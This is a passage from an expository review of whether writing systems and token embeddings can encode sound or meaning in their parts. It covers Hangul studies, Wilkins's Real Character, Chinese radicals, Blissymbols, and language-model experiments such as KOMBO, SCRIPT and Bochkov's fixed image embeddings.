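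Meaning may be easier to notice than voicing, and some evidence for this comes from children. Byrne (1996), in *The learnability of the alphabetic principle*, taught preschoolers to read *hat* and *hats*, and *book* and *books*, where the added *s* has both a sound and a meaning. All of them could then tell that *bikes* was "bikes" and not "bike", so they had linked the *s* to the plural. But only the children who already knew the sound of the letter *s* could tell that *bus* was "bus" and not "bug". Similarly, children who had learned *small* and *smaller* could carry the ending over to *mean* and *meaner*, but not to *corn* and *corner*, where *-er* has the same sound but doesn't mean "more".

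Adults do not always notice a mark for meaning, though. In Rastle, Lally and colleagues (2021), *The Dramatic Impact of Explicit Instruction on Learning to Read*, 48 adults learned invented words in two artificial scripts. Every word had four symbols, and the last was silent. In one script, the silent symbol showed which of four familiar categories the word belonged to: animals, fruits and vegetables, vehicles, or tools. Half of the participants had to discover the system for themselves, with up to 18 hours of practice over about two weeks. When asked to sort new words into the four categories, nearly half of this group did no better than guessing.

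The training may explain the difference between the two studies. Byrne's children saw pairs of words that differed only in the *s*, so it was hard to miss. Rastle's adults could learn each word as a whole and ignore its last symbol, and many apparently did. They were poor at telling a studied word from a copy with a different last symbol. An accessible meaning makes a part easier to learn, but people also need a reason to look at that part.

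### Preferring a mapping and reading by it

The evidence looks more favourable to featural scripts when people only have to say which symbols suit which sounds. Jee asked 845 people in Britain, China and South Korea to do this. Each question gave a pair of sounds, such as /k/ and /g/, and they chose which of three pairs of symbols they thought fitted best. The symbols came from old scripts such as Phoenician and Old Hungarian.

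Jee had chosen the symbols so that, over ten questions, more similar sounds went with more similar symbols. Each of the three options used a different measure of similarity, based on the one that had best matched shape to sound in one script. The English-type pairs used the amount of ink, the Chinese-type pairs used the complexity of the outline, and the Korean-type pairs used the Hausdorff distance, which compares the shapes themselves. Jee expected people to prefer the type found in their own script.

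The British and Chinese participants clearly preferred the Korean type. The Korean participants chose it about as often as the English type, and all three groups liked the Chinese type least. Jee calls the preference for the Korean type universal, which is too strong given the Korean results. Jee suggests that Koreans know Hangul was designed to match shapes to sounds and may have avoided the option that resembled it, but this is a guess because the study did not include interviews.

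The choice of symbols is a more general problem. All 845 participants answered the same ten questions in the same order, and a large number of participants does not make up for having only ten examples of each type. Some pairs may have appealed to people for reasons unrelated to the sounds. The Korean-type pairs also did well on the other measures. For instance, their differences in ink closely followed the differences in sound (rank correlation 0.86). Jee acknowledges that people may have liked pairs that matched the sounds in several ways at once. Because the symbols came from existing scripts, similar ones did not necessarily share a part with a fixed meaning, so the study concerns overall resemblance more than featural design.

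Choosing a mapping between symbols and sounds is also much easier than using one to read. Jee's participants had the two sounds and all the candidate symbols in front of them, and they were asked to compare them. A learner who meets one letter at a time has to think to compare the letters, remember the earlier ones, and work out which difference in shape goes with which difference in sound. When Jee and colleagues had students in Edinburgh learn real Hangul letters without instruction, the students did not do significantly better with the true sounds than with shuffled ones.

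In interviews afterwards, the students said they had looked for patterns, even in the shuffled set, where there were none. Many relied on characters they already knew, linking ㅅ with the Chinese character 人, for example. They did notice how Hangul combines vowels, and one student spotted for herself that ㅚ is an exception. A learner can say the parts of a combined vowel separately, much like Byrne's onsets and rimes, but aspiration and tenseness are harder to separate from their consonant.

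### What practised readers do with the strokes

Lifelong Hangul readers must at least see the added strokes, or they would confuse ㄱ with ㅋ. In *Visual letter similarity effects in Korean word recognition*, Bae, Lee and Pae (2024) used *priming* to study how the strokes affect reading. In priming, a string of letters, the prime, affects how a person responds to a later word, the target. If a prime that looks like the target helps people recognise the target, their visual system has probably treated some of the letters as the same.

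In one experiment, people decided whether the target was a real word. Similar-looking primes helped only if they lacked the added stroke. For instance, a prime with ㄱ could help with a word containing ㅋ, but not the reverse. In another experiment, people judged whether two words were the same, and similar-looking primes helped with or without the stroke.

Bae and colleagues conclude that readers are at first unsure which letter they are seeing and use the stroke to decide. This fits the difference between the two kinds of prime, because a stroke that is present is good evidence against the plain letter, while a stroke that seems missing early in reading might not have registered yet. The difference did not appear in the matching task, so it seems to depend on what the reader is doing with the word.

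Readers could produce these results without knowing that the stroke stands for aspiration. Readers of English use the tail of a Q to distinguish it from an O, though the tail has no phonetic meaning. To find out whether Korean readers use the stroke as a sign of sound, researchers would have to compare pairs of letters that look equally similar but differ in how closely their sounds are related. Until then, these results are compatible with DeFrancis's claim that readers do not use the principle.

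### The key and practice with it

People succeeded most clearly when someone explained the code to them. In the study by Rastle and colleagues, half of the participants had a lesson of about 30 minutes on which symbols stood for which sounds and categories before they began practising whole words. The lesson included practice with feedback and took up about 3% of their training time. At the end of training, all of them sorted new words into the right categories almost perfectly, and nearly all could read new words aloud. Only five of the 24 people who had no lesson did as well on both tasks. Most of the others had discovered one part of the system but not the other.

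The two groups were much closer on the words they had practised, and equally good at giving their meanings. Testing only those words would have made the lesson seem to matter little. Good performance on familiar symbols therefore does not show that people can read unfamiliar ones, so glyphs drawn from a language model would also need a transfer test.

Rastle's lesson, which explained the rule, also changed what people paid attention to. Participants who had taken it could easily spot when a familiar word had the wrong last symbol, but only in the script where that symbol had a meaning. Byrne and Carroll's hint, which told students only that a rule existed, had no comparable effect.

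A key is not enough if people cannot perceive the property it refers to. The Edinburgh students had most trouble with the letters for tense consonants, mainly because they couldn't hear how these differed from plain ones. One student eventually learned to hear the difference, but too late for it to help her. The doubled letter that marks a tense consonant is easy to see, but knowing what it means doesn't help someone to whom ㄱ and ㄲ sound alike. Byrne and Fielding-Barnsley (1989), in *Phonemic Awareness and Letter Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in 64 children aged three to five who could not yet read. To grasp how an alphabet works, the children needed both to know which letters went with which sounds and to be aware of separate sounds within words.

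This explains why Byrne's 1984 phonetics lesson worked. It told people what to look for and also taught them to notice voicing. Rastle's participants did not need that kind of help with animals and tools, so half an hour was enough to introduce all 40 symbols of the two scripts. But only four of those symbols stood for meanings, no word had more than one of the four, and the participants practised for eight more days.

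## Can written symbols show meanings the way featural letters show sounds?

The silent symbols in the study by Rastle and colleagues covered only four categories. A readable token embedding would also need parts for everything else words can mean. Hangul's designers could start from a short, stable list of sounds, but nobody has a comparable list of concepts. It also isn't obvious which properties of a dog or a debt a symbol should show.

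John Wilkins, a founding member of the Royal Society, made the best-known attempt to draw up such a list. His *An Essay Towards a Real Character* (1668) proposed a writing system whose symbols stand for things and ideas rather than the words of any one language. He wanted people who learned the symbols to also learn something about the nature of what they stood for.

### How Wilkins built a word

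Wilkins sorted the world into three levels. The top level has 40 *genera*, broad classes such as Beast, Element and Family Relation. Each genus splits into *differences*, and each difference into *species*, which are the individual concepts. *The Search for the Perfect Language* (Eco, 1995) counts 251 differences and 2,030 species in Wilkins's tables, which fill 270 pages. *John Wilkins, An Essay towards a Real Character (1668)* (Engel, Loughnane and Williams, 2016) counts 252 and 2,034.

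A written symbol starts as a dash. A mark in the middle gives the genus, a hook on the left end gives the difference, and a hook on the right end gives the species. Wilkins also made the symbols pronounceable. The genus becomes a syllable, the difference a consonant and the species a vowel. To demonstrate the system, he translated the Lord's Prayer and explained it word by word. "Our Father" is *Hai coba*, and *coba* breaks down like this:

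- *co*: the genus of family relations
- *b*: the first difference in that genus, relations by blood
- *a*: the second species in that difference, a parent

Adding *s* gives the other member of a pair, so *cobas* is "son".

The parts of Wilkins's words are less informative than their resemblance to a featural script suggests. The consonants stand for numbers, with B for the first difference, D for the second, G for the third and so on. A *b* therefore means "related by blood" after *co*, "fire" after *de* (the syllable for elements), and "social rank" after the syllable for civil relations. The effect of Hangul's added stroke also depends on the letter it is added to, but Hangul has five series of consonants and Wilkins has 40 lists. The vowels number the species in the same way. α and *a* are separate vowels, so *debα* is "flame" and *deba* is "comet", and nothing about the vowels suggests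 which is which.

A reader who has memorised the 40 genera can tell that an unfamiliar word beginning with *co* names a family relation, and one who has also memorised the 251 differences can tell that *cob* narrows this to a relation by blood. The last letter only gives the word's position in a list, so it is more like the digits in Bochkov's token codes, which identify a token without describing it, than like a stroke in Hangul.

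Eco shows how little a reader learns about a dog from this. "Dog" is *zitα*, the first species of the fifth difference of Beasts, and "wolf" is *zitαs*. The *s* means only that the wolf is the dog's partner in the table, just as the son is the parent's. A reader has to find out how the two animals differ from the table, where Wilkins explains in English that the dog is known for "tameness and docility" and the wolf for "enmity to sheep". Eco compares *zitα* to a pointer in a computer, which gives access to information stored elsewhere. A token's ID number works in the same way.

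### One classification among many

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges made Wilkins famous again with a short 1942 essay, *Analytical Language of John Wilkins*. He argued that every classification of the universe is arbitrary and full of guesses, because we don't know what the universe is.

As Eco points out, Wilkins's tables cover the world of a seventeenth-century Englishman, with God, beer and the ranks of the army and the church all in one scheme. Wilkins arranged the species in pairs to make them easier to remember, but the pairs follow no single rule. Good is paired with its opposite, evil, while butter is paired with cheese, which isn't its opposite. The botanist John Ray, who classified the plants, complained that he had to make the scheme regular instead of following nature.

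Wilkins had partly conceded the point. He admitted that the essences of things were largely unknown, and instead defined things by their properties and circumstances. He also wrote that he did not know how to make characters people could understand at first sight, and that his would have to be "by institution", meaning by convention. Eco notes that Wilkins considered the classification a first draft and asked the Royal Society to help revise it. Alex Wright, who researched Wilkins for a book, thinks Borges never read Wilkins and treated him unfairly.

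These replies defend Wilkins better than they defend his system. A committee would have removed some of the odd pairings, but it would still have had to decide which properties come first. An arbitrary scheme can still work, as it does in libraries, where readers find the books and a librarian can move a book without renaming it. But in Wilkins's language, moving an animal to another genus changes its name, and everyone who learned the old name has to learn a new one.

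According to *John Wilkins' Essay (1668)*, a history of the book's reception, Wilkins's contemporaries tried to improve his classification and eventually rejected the scheme. The scheme later helped inspire Peter Mark Roget's *Thesaurus*, which also sorts words by meaning but leaves the words as they are.

### Where to put the whale

Borges quotes Wilkins's description of the whale as a "viviparous, oblong fish". Dogs are also viviparous, meaning that they give birth to live young, but Wilkins put them under Beasts, so the two names start with different syllables. Neither name has a letter for "viviparous", because the consonants only number the differences within a genus. The whale's name resembles a carp's, and a reader would not learn from it that whales have anything in common with dogs.

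Moving the whale to Beasts would only reverse the problem, because its name would no longer show that it lives in the sea. Any tree has this difficulty with properties that cut across its branches. The obvious alternative is to drop the tree and give each property its own mark:

| | Lives in water | Bears live young | Breathes air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | yes | yes | yes |
| Carp | yes | no | no |
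| Dog | no | yes | yes |
| Hen | no | no | yes |

The whale now matches the carp on one property and the dog on two, and a reader can see which ones. Nobody has to decide whether living in water matters more than bearing live young. Independent features are clearly better than a tree at showing how things are alike.

They work less well for a whole vocabulary, because most properties apply to only a small part of it. A debt doesn't live in water, bear young or breathe air. If the absence of a mark means "no", a debt differs from a hen by only one mark, which makes it closer to a hen than a whale is. Wilkins's tree avoids this because it uses the distinction about bearing young only for things already classified as animals.

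Properties that rarely apply also have low informativeness, in the sense that Kim and colleagues used for letter shapes. If 100 of Wilkins's 2,030 species bear live young, a mark for that property separates only 9% of species pairs, compared with 50% for a mark on half of the species. Eleven marks could distinguish 2¹¹ = 2,048 species, but only if nearly every combination of marks belonged to some species. The binary digits of an ID number are this efficient, but the individual digits have no meaning. A code made of meaningful properties needs many more marks, and it still needs something extra to separate pairs such as the dog and the wolf, which match on all three properties in the table.

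A system could combine the two, using a tree for the broad classes and independent features within each class. But some concepts belong in more than one class. Eco gives the example of defence, which Wilkins listed as *coco* among family relations, where it is the opposite of deserting someone, and as *sibα* among military relations, where it is the opposite of attack. The two ideas are related, but their names share no letters.

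Eco suggests reading the tables as an early form of hypertext, in which each concept links to many others and can appear in several places. This reading would remove many of the contradictions. But the links would be in the tables, not the symbols, so a reader would still have to look them up. Eco accepts that on this reading Wilkins was no longer designing a perfect language.

### Similar names for similar things

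In an example on page 415, Wilkins made a mistake in his own language, writing *gαde* ("barley") when he meant *gαpe* ("tulip"). He repeated the error in the word for ramsons, a kind of wild garlic. Eco found the mistake by checking the tables, and observes that nobody would confuse "tulip" with "barley" in English. In Wilkins's language both are herbs, so their names differ by only one consonant.

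One slip is only an anecdote, but it follows from the design. As in Hangul, the most similar items have the most similar forms, and people tend to mention things with similar meanings in the same situations. Someone who mishears "pig" as "wig" on a farm can correct the mistake from context, but if the words for "sheep" and "cow" were *feb* and *peb*, both would fit the context.

Gasser (2004), in *The Origins of Arbitrariness in Language*, used small neural networks to study when this becomes a problem. In his artificial languages, each meaning and each word was a list of three numbers from 1 to 10. In the arbitrary languages, he paired words with meanings at random. In the systematic ones, which he called iconic, each word matched its meaning on two of the three numbers, so the meaning (3, 5, 8) could have the word (3, 2, 8). He trained the networks to produce the right word for each meaning,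 with small random errors in both the words and the meanings.

With 15 words, the networks learned the systematic language better throughout. With 100 words, they learned the systematic language more easily at first but eventually learned the arbitrary one better, because the systematic language's words were more crowded. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible words, and an arbitrary language can use any of them for any meaning. In the systematic language, only 28 of them match a given meaning on at least two numbers, and similar meanings have to share many of the same 28. This puts the words close together, so small errors can turn one into another.

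The result depends on how much space there is. When Gasser used four numbers instead of three, the long-term advantage of the arbitrary language disappeared. An embedding of 2,048 numbers has far more room, so crowding may be less of a problem for a model than for a person who has to distinguish glyphs made of a few strokes.

Gasser also tried a different kind of network, which sorts each pairing of word and meaning into its own category. It kept the words of an arbitrary language apart better, even with four numbers. But when he tested word comprehension, its answers for the systematic language were slightly closer to the intended meaning on average. It confused more words in that language, but their meanings were similar. Wilkins's slip was also a near miss, since barley is at least a plant. A near miss may be good enough for sorting plants in a catalogue but not for choosing which berries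 to eat.

### When shared parts help learners

Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva (2011), in *The arbitrariness of the sign*, doubted that crowding explains why real vocabularies are mostly arbitrary, because human speech allows many more distinct words than Gasser's languages did. They proposed that systematic forms help people learn what kind of thing a word refers to, while arbitrary forms help them learn which particular thing it refers to.

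They tested this by teaching students 12 invented words for 12 pictures, six of objects and six of actions. Half the words used hissing or buzzing consonants such as /f/, and the other half used /k/ and /g/. In the systematic version, one type of word named the objects and the other named the actions. In the arbitrary version, each type named three objects and three actions. After each of four rounds of training, the students heard every word and chose a picture. The researchers counted how often they chose the right kind of picture (object or action) and how often they chose the exact picture.

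In the first experiment, with 12 students in each group, the systematic words made it much easier to choose the right kind of picture but made no significant difference to choosing the specific picture.

The second experiment added a context word before each invented word, one for objects and another for actions, much as *the* tends to come before nouns in English. This time the students with arbitrary words improved faster. The share of pictures they identified correctly rose by 35 percentage points between the first and last tests, compared with 18 points for the students with systematic words. The context word already told both groups whether to look for an object or an action, so the sound of a systematic word largely repeated that information. The sound of an arbitrary word helped students tell one object from another.

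This evidence for arbitrary words is weaker than it looks, because the students who learned them started lower and the two groups did not differ significantly over all four tests. The computer simulation of the same task gives a clearer result. With context, the network took an average of 190 rounds of training to learn every arbitrary word and 278 to learn every systematic one. Without context, it took 312 for arbitrary words and 280 for systematic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

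The third experiment combined the two designs. The last consonant of each word showed whether it named an object or an action, the rest of the word was arbitrary, and there was no context word. Students who learned these words chose the right kind of picture 81% of the time and the right picture 61% of the time. A new group that learned fully arbitrary words did so 73% and 48% of the time. Students who learned the mixed words were also better at identifying the right picture than those who learned the fully systematic words in the first experiment, but no better at identifying the right kind. That comparison is less reliable because it is between small groups from separate experiments.

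Monaghan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 5,000 common English nouns and verbs, and 5,000 French ones. They used a statistical method to guess whether a word was a noun or a verb from its first or last few sounds. In English, the method was right for 92% of words when it used endings and 72% when it used beginnings. In French, the figures were 90% and 64%. About three-quarters of the words in each language were nouns, so calling every word a noun would be more accurate than using the method with beginnings. The endings do carry information about whether a word is a noun or a verb, much of it from suffixes. The beginnings were more varied, which helps listeners identify the particular word.

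Real vocabularies also have other small systematic groups. Many English words that begin with *gl-*, such as *glow* and *glitter*, have to do with light. Dingemanse, Blasi and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitrariness, iconicity and systematicity in language*, argue that such links between form and meaning are more common than linguists had assumed. None of these links is nearly as systematic as the scheme Wilkins attempted. Even the successful mixed words in the third experiment showed only whether something was an object or an action. The experiments favour designing readable symbols with a few shared parts for broad categories and making the rest of each symbol distinctive.

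### Chinese characters

Chinese characters have used a similar division for more than two thousand years. Most combine a *semantic radical*, which hints at the meaning, with a part that hints at the pronunciation. In 鲤 *lǐ*, "carp", the radical 鱼, "fish", is on the left. The right part, 里 *lǐ*, means "village" or a unit of distance by itself, but here it only suggests the sound. Someone who has never seen 鲤 can guess that it names a kind of fish. If they know the spoken Chinese word for carp, they may be able to work out which fish it is.

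The same radical appears in 鲸 *jīng*, "whale", next to 京 *jīng*, "capital city". A reader who relies on the radical will correctly guess that the character names something that lives in the sea, but will wrongly guess that it is a fish. Chinese speakers know that whales are mammals, but the character still reflects the older classification, which Wilkins also used.

The mistake matters less in Chinese than it would in Wilkins's language because each radical covers many characters and so can give only a rough idea of their meaning. Traditional dictionaries sort tens of thousands of characters under 214 radicals. The other part of the character helps to distinguish the carp from the whale, and readers learn the characters for words they already know how to say. The system therefore doesn't need a complete and consistent classification of the world, but for the same reason, a reader cannot work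 out a definition from the parts.

### Blissymbols

Charles Bliss wanted symbols that people could read without sharing a language. He got the idea from Chinese characters, which he studied as a refugee in Shanghai during the Second World War. His system, now called Blissymbols, builds meanings from drawings. A heart stands for feeling. Adding an upward arrow makes it "happy", and adding a downward arrow makes it "sad". The arrows keep a recognisable meaning when they move from one symbol to another, unlike Wilkins's consonants. Teachers have used the system since the 1970s with children who cannot speak.

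According to Languagehat's *The bookshelf in the land of invented languages*, a linguist's history of invented languages explains why Bliss was wrong to believe that Chinese characters already served as an international means of communication. J. Marshall Unger, a linguist who specialises in Japanese, criticises the wider claim that symbols can convey meanings independently of any language, which he calls "the myth of disembodied meaning" in his book *Ideogram* (2004). He argues that people who read Chinese characters are reading Chinese or another language they know, rather than receiving ideas directly from the characters.

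The objection is strong against the claim that Blissymbols are universal. An upward arrow next to a heart could just as well mean "excited", "proud" or "in love", so a reader has to learn which word it stands for. The objection is weaker against the more modest idea that shared parts can help people who already know the language and the convention. For example, the 鱼 in 鲤 narrows down the character's meaning for someone who has learned that 鱼 means "fish".

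## What do neural networks do with letters built from shared parts?

Readers of Hangul or Chinese have to see the parts of a letter before they can use them. A programmer can let a language model skip that step by giving it the parts as separate inputs. *KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) did this for Korean.

Korean language models usually split text into tokens made of whole syllable blocks, so the input doesn't show that 차, the stem of "to be cold", and 찬, the form used before a noun, differ by a single letter.

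### Merging jamo into characters

KOMBO starts from single letters, or *jamo*, and builds a vector for each character in five steps:

1. Split the character into its first consonant, vowel and final consonant. If there is no final consonant, an empty marker takes its place, so 차 becomes ㅊ, ㅏ and a blank, while 찬 becomes ㅊ, ㅏ and ㄴ.
2. Look up a learned vector for each piece. The table has 170 entries, compared with 32,000 in a typical Korean vocabulary.
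3. Pass the vectors through a small network in which each one takes in information from its neighbours.
4. Add the vectors for the first consonant and the vowel, position by position.
5. Stack the result on top of the vector for the final consonant, and combine the two with a small learned filter and an average.

If I, V and F are the three vectors after step 3, the character's vector is:

character = average(filter([I + V ; F]))

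The order comes from the 1446 commentary on Hangul, which places the first consonant above or to the left of the vowel and the final consonant below both. The character vectors then go into BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a text. During training, KOMBO hides all three pieces of a character together, so the model cannot predict one piece from the other two.

To find out which steps matter, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the scores on three language tasks. The full system scored 75.74, and removing the merging lowered the average to 73.72. Replacing Hangul's rules with two general-purpose methods of shortening the input lowered it to about 65. Removing step 3 lowered it the most, to 59.53.

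Step 3 also makes the result hard to read. It mixes information from the surrounding letters into each letter's vector, so the vector for ㅊ in 차 differs from the one in 찬. Even someone who knew all 170 starting vectors could not subtract the one for ㅊ from the finished vector for 차 and expect to be left with the one for ㅏ.

KOMBO got 73.77% right on KorNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A BERT model of the same size with the best conventional tokens got 73.76%. KOMBO did much better at finding exact answers in a passage (77.47% against 66.20%) and slightly worse at judging film reviews.

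KOMBO's clearest advantage was with typing errors that replace a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. At a replacement rate of 40%, KOMBO scored 68.06% on KorNLI, while the conventional model's score fell to 62.07%. A wrong letter changes one of KOMBO's pieces, but in the conventional model it can turn a familiar token into one that was rare in training. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered both models' scores about equally.

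### Splitting the letters into strokes

A model that takes jamo as its smallest units treats Hangul like any other alphabet. ㄱ and ㅋ have separate entries in the embedding table, and the model has to learn anything they have in common during training. To give a model the parts that letters share, researchers have to split the letters themselves. In 2022, Nayeon Kim and colleagues proposed a method that splits ㅋ into ㄱ and a stroke, and ㅏ into the upright line and the dot that Hangul's inventors combined to make it.

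KOMBO's designers tried these smaller units too, both in their own system and in a plain BERT without the merging steps. The scores are percentages correct on KorNLI:

| Units | Pieces per character in KOMBO | KOMBO | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole jamo | 3 | 73.77 | 64.73 |
| Vowels split | 7 | 72.13 | 57.37 |
| Consonants split into strokes | 9 | 70.58 | 57.66 |
| Both split | 13 | 65.97 | 50.52 |

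Whole jamo did best and the smallest pieces did worst in both systems. The two middle rows are in the opposite order in plain BERT, but they differ there by only 0.3 points.

Kim and colleagues suspect that featural units did worse here because the models received less text. The models could take in only a limited number of pieces at a time, 128 during the main training, so splitting the letters further may have cut off more of the text. If the limit applied to the smallest pieces, as this explanation implies, a model with whole jamo could take in about 42 characters at once, and a model with everything split fewer than ten. Consistent with this, KOMBO's scores fall steadily as the number of pieces rises. To test whether the lost text or the featural units themselves lowered the scores, someone would have to give every model the same amount of text, whatever its number of pieces.

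Strokes also seem unlikely to help much on a test like KorNLI, because they show which sounds are alike and the test is about meaning. Knowing that 달 "moon" and 탈 "mask" sound alike doesn't help a model decide whether one sentence contradicts another.

### Adding jamo to an existing model

KOMBO requires training a new model from scratch, whereas *SCRIPT*, from the same research group, adds jamo information to an existing model. It keeps each token's original embedding, builds a second vector from the token's jamo, and combines the two. Researchers train the new part only when they fine-tune the model for a particular task.

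The case for doing this comes from Korean grammar. 자다 "sleep" becomes 잤다 "slept" by adding one consonant to the first character. In a corpus of three million words, 92.75% of the characters that differed from their dictionary form had changed only in part, and the rest had been replaced by a different character. The percentage leaves out characters that stayed the same, so it does not mean that most Korean characters change. It does show that a model with whole characters as its smallest units misses a lot of regular grammar. However, the parts that change are letters, not the strokes that make Hangul featural.

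The gains were modest, averaging at most 1.6 percentage points across nine tests of understanding, and a few scores did not change. The largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, went from 83.99% to 85.77% on KorNLI. *SCRIPT* leaves open whether larger models would benefit, since they may already have learned the same regularities from text.

The paper also compares unit sizes a second time, on five tasks with a small model called KoGPT2. The model averaged 72.16 alone and 73.85 with jamo added. With consonants split into strokes the average was 72.36, and with everything split it was 71.97, slightly worse than adding nothing. A short window during the main training cannot explain this result, because the added part does not go through that training. Most of the difference between jamo and strokes comes from one task, picking the more likely cause or effect of an event, where jamo scored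 70.90 and strokes 65.20. On a test of yes-or-no questions, strokes did as well as jamo. The evidence that strokes are less useful than letters is therefore a little stronger than it would be from KOMBO's results alone, but it depends heavily on a single task.

Adding jamo also raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a verb and its past tense, from 0.71 to 0.80 over 50 pairs. *SCRIPT* treats this as a better grasp of grammar, and it may be. But 자다 "sleep" and 잤다 "slept" share most of their letters, so any embeddings built from letters will tend to be close together. The same might happen with 자다 and 차다 "be cold", which are unrelated. A comparison with similarly spelled but unrelated words would show how much of the increase comes from grammar.

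KOMBO, which takes only jamo as input, did worse than BERT at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 68.91, while BERT scored 73.14 with ordinary tokens and 74.30 with jamo added. Letters seem to work best as a supplement to what a model has learned about whole words.

Neither paper tested whether people could read anything from the vectors. Better scores show that the model can use the jamo, but a person still could not look at a finished vector and tell which letters or meaning it stands for.

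### What language models can tell about Chinese characters

A model receives a Chinese character as one token or a few arbitrary bytes, neither of which shows the character's parts, so it can learn them only from training text that describes them. Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, compiled a dataset of 14,648 characters and asked models to list each character's components from top to bottom and left to right. For 花 *huā*, "flower", the correct answer is 艹, which marks plants, followed by 化 *huà*, which hints at the sound.

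The models could often name the first component but rarely the others. Claude 3 got the first right 70% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 0.4%. GPT-4 got 58%, 6.3% and 0.2%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 5.6%, 1.0% and 7.6%, so both models did worse than that on the third component.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models infer a character's components from its meaning. The first component often hints at what the character means, so a model that connects 花 with flowers can guess the plant component without any information about the character's shape. It can't guess the sound component this way. If they are right, the models did the reverse of what a reader does when using a component to guess the meaning of an unfamiliar character.

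Even when the researchers also supplied an image of the character, Claude 3 named the first component correctly only 8.8% of the time. Baidu's Ernie-4 did much better on second components, at 34%, but the researchers had to test it by hand on just 100 characters. Further training on examples did not help GPT-3.5 list components, but it raised accuracy from 17% to 72% on the reverse task of naming a character from its components, although that task used more common characters.

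PIXEL, a model that reads text as images, was much better than the other models at identifying a character's overall layout, such as whether its parts are side by side or one above the other. It scored 84.57 out of 100, although it had seen only English before the researchers trained it on Chinese examples. Ernie-4 came second with 54.30, and always choosing the most common layout would score 52.86.

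Some of the models' apparent knowledge of how Chinese characters are laid out may come from the characters' Unicode numbers, which are ordered largely by main component and number of remaining strokes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the characters with these numbers, a retrained GPT-3.5 identified the layout 39.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% when given only the pronunciation.

### Telling a model to use the components

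Wu and colleagues also told models to guess at unfamiliar words from their components, as Chinese readers do. In one task, the model had to identify a word's part of speech. On one set of sentences, GPT-3.5 improved from 62.6 to 69.9 when it worked out the components itself, and to 73.5 when the researchers supplied the correct ones. GPT-4 gained only about one point, from 76.2 to 77.4. The small model Ernie-Lite gained nothing when it worked out the components itself, but gained 11 points when it was given the correct ones.

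The components may not account for all of the improvement. In a breakdown of 1,000 answers, GPT-3.5 got about 609 right with the ordinary prompt and 692 when the prompt included the correct components. It used the components for only 123 words and got 81 of those right. Those words could account for the whole gain only if the model would otherwise have got nearly all of them wrong, which is unlikely because it got about 61% of all answers right with the ordinary prompt. The longer prompt also contained other advice, including that characters with more components tend to be nouns.

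Results on two other tasks were mixed. Claude 3 improved by four points at finding the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper text, while Qwen 72B got worse by three. Most models improved on this task for sentences where they had flagged an unfamiliar word, which is where components should be most useful. Most models already scored around 90 or higher at dividing sentences into words, and the changes were generally small.

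### Newer tests

These models are now old, and newer ones have done better on at least some examples. On *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models handle the pieces of tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly split the character 究 into 穴 "cave" and 九 "nine". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months earlier, gave 小 and 糸, which aren't in it. But the two models had similar overall scores on the Chinese tasks, at 45% and 42%.

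*EXECUTE* (2025) extends this kind of test to Korean by having models split syllable blocks into jamo, put them back together, and check whether a block contains a given letter. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) tests voice conversation models on the components of Chinese characters and reports that every model failed most of the time.

A model can pass many of these tests by recalling a dictionary entry. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) prevents this by using fake characters, made by altering the strokes or components of real ones. No dictionary lists them, so a model has to examine the image to notice that something is wrong. This test is closer to Byrne's transfer tests.

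Building the parts into the embeddings seems to help most with unfamiliar characters. *CNM-BERT* (2026) adds a description of each Chinese character's structure to a BERT model. On a general benchmark of Chinese understanding, it beat the best competitor by only 0.18 points in its smaller version and 0.19 in its larger one. On characters missing from the vocabulary, it beat ChineseBERT, an earlier model that uses images and pronunciation, by 9.8 points on questions about structure and 7.7 on questions about radicals. KOMBO's use of parts likewise helped more with typing errors than with ordinary text.

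### Pictures of tokens as embeddings

In all of these systems, training can still adjust the embeddings. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, instead fixed them in advance, using pictures of the tokens. A program draws each token in a standard font, squeezes the drawing into 32 by 32 pixels and turns the pixels into a list of 1,024 numbers. A statistical method then re-expresses the lists so that the first numbers capture the biggest differences between the drawings. The resulting list is the token's embedding, and training changes only the layers above it.

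The models had between 0.2 and 0.5 billion parameters and learned from about 9 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. Bochkov compared them with models of the same design that had learned embeddings, which started as random numbers and changed during training. Among the larger models, those with fixed embeddings and those with learned embeddings improved at predicting text at nearly the same rate.

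Bochkov puts more weight on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. A model for English and Russian scored 22.29% with fixed pictures and 11.37% with learned embeddings. He calls this a nearly twofold advantage in reasoning. He explains it by saying that learned embeddings have to represent both what a token looks like and what it means, and that the two tasks interfere.

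But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both models scored below that, so the gap between them can't show that either was better at reasoning. A score of 11% may mean that the model often failed to produce a usable answer. Some of the models with fixed pictures scored above 30% in individual subjects, but a model that favours one answer letter can do that in subjects where that letter is correct more often.

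The advantage was also inconsistent. Two more models used fixed pictures with a vocabulary copied from another company's model. On the 20 subjects Bochkov lists separately, they scored between about 4% and 16%, no better than the models with learned embeddings.

The similar learning rates are better evidence. Bochkov's models with pictures, like his later ones with binary ID codes, learned to predict text without any meaning in their token embeddings. When he replaced the pictures with random black and white dots, the model still learned, though five to ten times more slowly. The pictures may give the network a useful start because related spellings such as *walk* and *walks* look alike in them, but not in random dots.

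Bochkov's experiments show that token embeddings do not have to carry meaning, but his conclusion that meaning is not a property of embeddings at all goes too far. Embeddings in ordinary models may still acquire meaning when they are trained. In his plot of the learned embeddings of Mistral Nemo, an ordinary language model, numbers, professions and animals lie closer to others of their kind. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that shifting an ordinary embedding along a direction such as *beautiful* changed a model's answers. Researchers can therefore look for meaning in a particular model's token embeddings, but they are not guaranteed to find it.

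The fixed pictures are not a readable code, because their most visible groups correspond to token length. Longer tokens make denser images, since more letters have to fit into the same square. Someone who found two of these embeddings close together could guess that the tokens were about equally long, but would learn nothing about their meaning.

### Looking for Hangul's parts inside a network

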